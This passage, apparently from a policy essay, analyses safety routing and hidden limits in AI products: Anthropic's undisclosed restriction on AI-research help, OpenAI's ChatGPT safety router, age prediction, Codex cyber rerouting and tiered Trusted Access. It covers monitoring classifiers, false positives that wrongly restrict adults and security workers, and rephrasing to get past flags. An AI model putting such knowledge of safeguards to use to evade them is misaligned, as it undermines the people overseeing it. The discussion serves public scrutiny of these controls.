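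Anthropic could reply that the document applies to the model, and that here the company had changed the model's behaviour from outside. Forethought, a research organisation, worries about roughly this gap, because a promise about training is worth little if the company can quietly override it while the model runs. It proposes that companies pledge not to use such undisclosed interventions, and extend their published rules for models to the whole system around them. It would eventually like outsiders to verify this, because a pledge alone is weak protection.

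The hidden limits are also in tension with the system card, in which Anthropic assesses the risk that its models might undermine research at other AI developers. The company chose the limits, not the model, but a researcher at one of those developers might not have been able to tell the difference.

thezvi objects that every AI company already suppresses some kinds of answer through training, without telling users each time. That's true, but training usually affects everyone who sends the same request, so outsiders have a chance of finding the pattern. As Forethought points out, a company could apply a conditional limit to one political group or even one person, and remove it quickly. It would be much harder to discover.

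### The objection to restricting the subject

Some critics would object to the limit even if it were fully disclosed. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, which would increase its lead. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, described the measure in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* as protecting the company's market position in the name of safety.

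Lambert's complaint was partly about inconsistency. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, and asked why it didn't do the same for AI research. When Anthropic added a visible filter for AI research, he wrote that this addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

thezvi defends the restriction itself. He thinks a company can reasonably refuse to help its competitors build rival products, and notes that users who reach the limit still have Opus. The limit was also narrower than Anthropic's consumer terms, which, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes, could be read to prohibit almost any AI development.

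The safety argument is harder to assess. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about how serious the risk of speeding up AI development was. It also judged that Mythos 5 was well below the level of Anthropic's engineers and had not doubled the pace of the company's research. The concern isn't unreasonable, because a model can speed up a rival's work without being able to replace its engineers. But the system card has much stronger evidence of danger for hacking, where Anthropic measured how often the model could write working attacks. Anthropic also gains commercially from restricting help with AI development, so it has more reason to publish evidence that the restriction is needed.

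## Routing by subject and by user in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI faced a dispute over hidden model switching in September 2025, nine months before Anthropic did. People who had picked a particular model in ChatGPT found that a different one was answering some of their messages. OpenAI has since added two controls. One estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor and applies stricter rules if so. The other moved suspected hacking work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a weaker model. Unlike Cohere, which lets the developer choose a mode in advance, OpenAI applies these controls automatically, based on what the user writes and how the account is used.

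At launch, the three controls worked like this:

| | Safety router in ChatGPT | Age prediction in ChatGPT | Cyber rerouting in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| Trigger | A message on a sensitive or emotional subject | Signs that the user is under 18 | Signs of suspicious cyber activity |
| What changes | A model that OpenAI considers more careful answers that message | Stricter content rules apply to the account | A model with weaker hacking skills answers |
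| What the user can see | The model's name, if the user asks for it | A note in the account settings | A notice in Codex and the model's name in the logs |
| Remedy for a mistake | No way to turn it off | A selfie to prove age | A report to OpenAI, or an identity check |

### A more careful model for people in distress

ChatGPT already had a router when the dispute began. It chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

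OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would also route conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models applied the company's safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

Such conversations call for judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a frightened user who writes that aircraft are following them and stealing their thoughts. OpenAI wants the model to take the fear seriously, say plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggest people to talk to. A model that was merely agreeable might help the user plan a defence against the aircraft.

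OpenAI soon changed where it routed sensitive messages. According to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), those from people using a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to GPT-5 Instant, which responds faster than a reasoning model. OpenAI had just retrained ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model for these conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. This improvement probably made it unnecessary to wait for a reasoning model.

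### Objections from paying users

Lex writes in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that on 27 September users found some messages were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reports that in Lex's tests, harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own personality or awareness often triggered the switch. Another undocumented model seemed to handle requests that might involve something illegal.

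Paying customers were furious. Nobody could turn the routing off, and it was hard to tell when ChatGPT had switched models. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one subscriber who called the menu of models "basically UI theater".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that OpenAI was testing the system, that each switch applied to a single message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But he described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than the acute distress OpenAI had announced.

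This was weak disclosure, because a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. A prominent notice might upset someone in distress by revealing that software had classified them as at risk. A small label with the model's name would avoid that problem.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania, and it acknowledges that detecting enough of them means tolerating some false positives. Because such messages are so rare, most of those a sensitive detector flags are probably harmless, as with Fable 5's classifiers. Users whose messages are wrongly flagged still get an answer from a capable model. But The Decoder notes that many people had found GPT-5 colder than the older GPT-4o, so users who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth lost that warmth when they were rerouted, often in the middle of a personal conversation.

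### Estimating who is under 18

Nield compares the safety router to a television with parental controls locked on in a home without children. Some adults had a more literal version of that complaint about age prediction, which treated them as minors.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user may be under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, how its use changes over time, and the age the user gave. If so, ChatGPT limits gore, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. These limits apply to the whole account, so a wrong estimate lasts until someone corrects it.

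When a user's age is uncertain, the system applies the stricter rules, so it also restricts some adults. A teacher who opened a new account and mostly asked about homework could easily look like a pupil. OpenAI was open about this choice, saying in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. It also argued that knowing who is a minor lets it give adults more freedom.

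An adult can check the account settings and restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI calls this fast and simple, and it's a much better remedy than the safety router offered, but it still requires the adult to share a photo of their face to correct OpenAI's mistake. The announcement gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many adults are wrongly restricted.

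OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes the company's first published tests of its rules for minors. On deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules in 98.7% of tests on self-harm, 92.1% on emotional reliance and 80.8% on eating disorders.

Two months later, the watchdog Common Sense Media gave a much worse assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the group found most of the safeguards didn't work and advised people under 18 not to use ChatGPT. The group also found that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and didn't alert parents when their children discussed self-harm or suicide.

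These findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI tested the model without the surrounding safeguards. Its self-harm score, for example, doesn't measure whether a parent gets an alert. The friendliness is harder to reconcile with the score of 92.1% on emotional reliance, and suggests that the two organisations judged emotional reliance by different standards.

### Codex and the less capable model

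In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its system for grading dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Classifiers also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking.

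ChatGPT's safety router moves people in crisis to a model with better judgement, because a careless answer could harm them. The Codex control instead moves users to a less skilled model, because an attacker can do harm with code that works. A stronger model might be more likely to refuse the attacker, but it would do more damage if it misjudged the request. Fable 5's fallback to Opus follows the same reasoning.

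The direction of routing also determines whom a false positive affects. A person who mentions a bad day may get a more cautious reply than they wanted, while a security worker loses the capability they need, perhaps halfway through fixing a serious flaw.

OpenAI acknowledged that its system might flag legitimate security work, and occasionally work unrelated to security. It expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. At first the checks also applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

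Users learned more about these switches than about those in ChatGPT. A test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice, which OpenAI said it would soon add elsewhere. The logs recorded which model had answered. Users could report a mistake with the command "/feedback", and they could verify their identity to get GPT-5.3-Codex back.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

The identity check is part of a programme that OpenAI launched with the model. Like Anthropic's verification programmes, it checks the person as well as the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. Individuals can verify themselves online, companies can apply for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only group.

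By May 2026 there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests, one to write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw, and one to run it against a live server:

| Access level | Intended users | Write the demonstration | Run it on a live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Everyone | Flags the chat, or declines and offers defensive tools | No example given |
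| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes it | Declines |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group with stronger vetting, such as authorised break-in testers | No example given | Runs it |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. The levels therefore differ in which requests the model refuses, whereas the February rerouting changed how capable the model was.

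The notice for a flagged chat includes a link to Trusted Access and a suggestion to rephrase the request if the flag seems wrong. Rephrasing helps honest users who worded something badly, but the suggestion is odd for a safeguard because attackers will read it too. The link is more useful for professionals who expect to be flagged often.

To guard against stolen accounts, OpenAI has since June 2026 required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login protection. But verifying someone's identity doesn't establish whether they have permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI says wider access will depend on greater confidence in the user, the target and the authorisation. Even with Trusted Access, the safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

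### Evidence on whether routing helps

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in sensitive conversations. OpenAI had also retrained the default model, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, so the drop doesn't show that the router works.

In OpenAI's review of 630 answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Moving such conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 should therefore help a good deal, provided the router recognises them. If it recognised 60% of them, and the ones it missed were no more likely than the rest to get undesired answers, undesired answers would fall by 0.6 × 52%, or about 31%. OpenAI's report doesn't give the share that the router actually recognises. The clinicians agreed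 with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their ratings are uncertain.

Outside testers have struggled to separate the model's effects from those of the product around it. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) found that attempts to elicit harmful content succeeded in 38% of runs in ChatGPT's app and 62% through OpenAI's API, but the app and the API used different models, so they couldn't tell what caused the gap.

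Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger study on 31 August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real chats to make these users more realistic. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

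The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce ran these tests through the API, so the improvement comes from the models, not from ChatGPT's router.

Transluce also compared the APIs and consumer apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using special access from the companies. It found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, models were not generally safer in the apps. This is the closest thing to an independent test of routing, but it can't isolate the router's effect because the apps differ from the APIs in several ways, including their standing instructions and filters. A harmful difference could cancel out a helpful one. Measuring the router's effect would require running the same app and the same chosen model with routing on and off.

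Transluce also couldn't test the older models in their apps, because the apps no longer offer them. The router should have helped GPT-4o's users most, because it moved them to a much better model for these conversations. Someone already using a well-trained default model has less to gain from a switch. Transluce's results suggest that the router is unlikely to help today's users much, but they don't show how much it helped in 2025.

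Some of the remaining failures would be difficult for any router, because a request for help with a letter looks ordinary unless the system connects it with something the user said earlier. Transluce found that recent models still helped with stories about suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes, when details suggested the user was at risk. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model often urged the user to seek support and supplied the requested text in the same answer.

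OpenAI has tried to make that connection without changing models. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about serious warning signs in earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With the summaries and new training, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% on OpenAI's multi-conversation tests for suicide and self-harm and by 52% on those for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT overcautious in later chats.

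Training gains can also reverse from one model to the next. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the self-harm policy in 90.1% of its messages in simulated conversations, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the new model with real users. The app's safeguards may have compensated for the drop, or real conversations may have been easier than the simulated ones.

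### Routing with GPT-6

GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna, and those on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get GPT-6 Sol. Users can set how long the model reasons, from "Instant" to "Extra High". A separate "Pro" option uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

The release notes from 21 September to 30 October don't mention the safety router, so it's unclear whether it still works as it did in 2025. A safety router is less necessary when a single model can answer quickly or think for longer. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI already planned to merge the general router's functions into one model. A sensitive message could now trigger more reasoning in the same model, but the notes don't describe such a change.

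OpenAI offers dots, its always-on agents, only to eligible users aged 18 or over. If it enforces this limit with its age estimate, an adult mistaken for a minor could lose access to an agent as well as to violent fiction.

The controls on hacking have become stricter. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, a harsher response than having a weaker model answer. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch Astra could help with defensive work such as secure code review but could not create exploits.

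OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Customers can also use Daybreak Blue models in Codex Security Cloud, which scans code on GitHub for flaws and prepares fixes for people to review, but this doesn't give them access to the models outside that product. Because customers have to connect the code they want scanned, OpenAI has some control over the target as well as the user, which an identity check alone can't provide.
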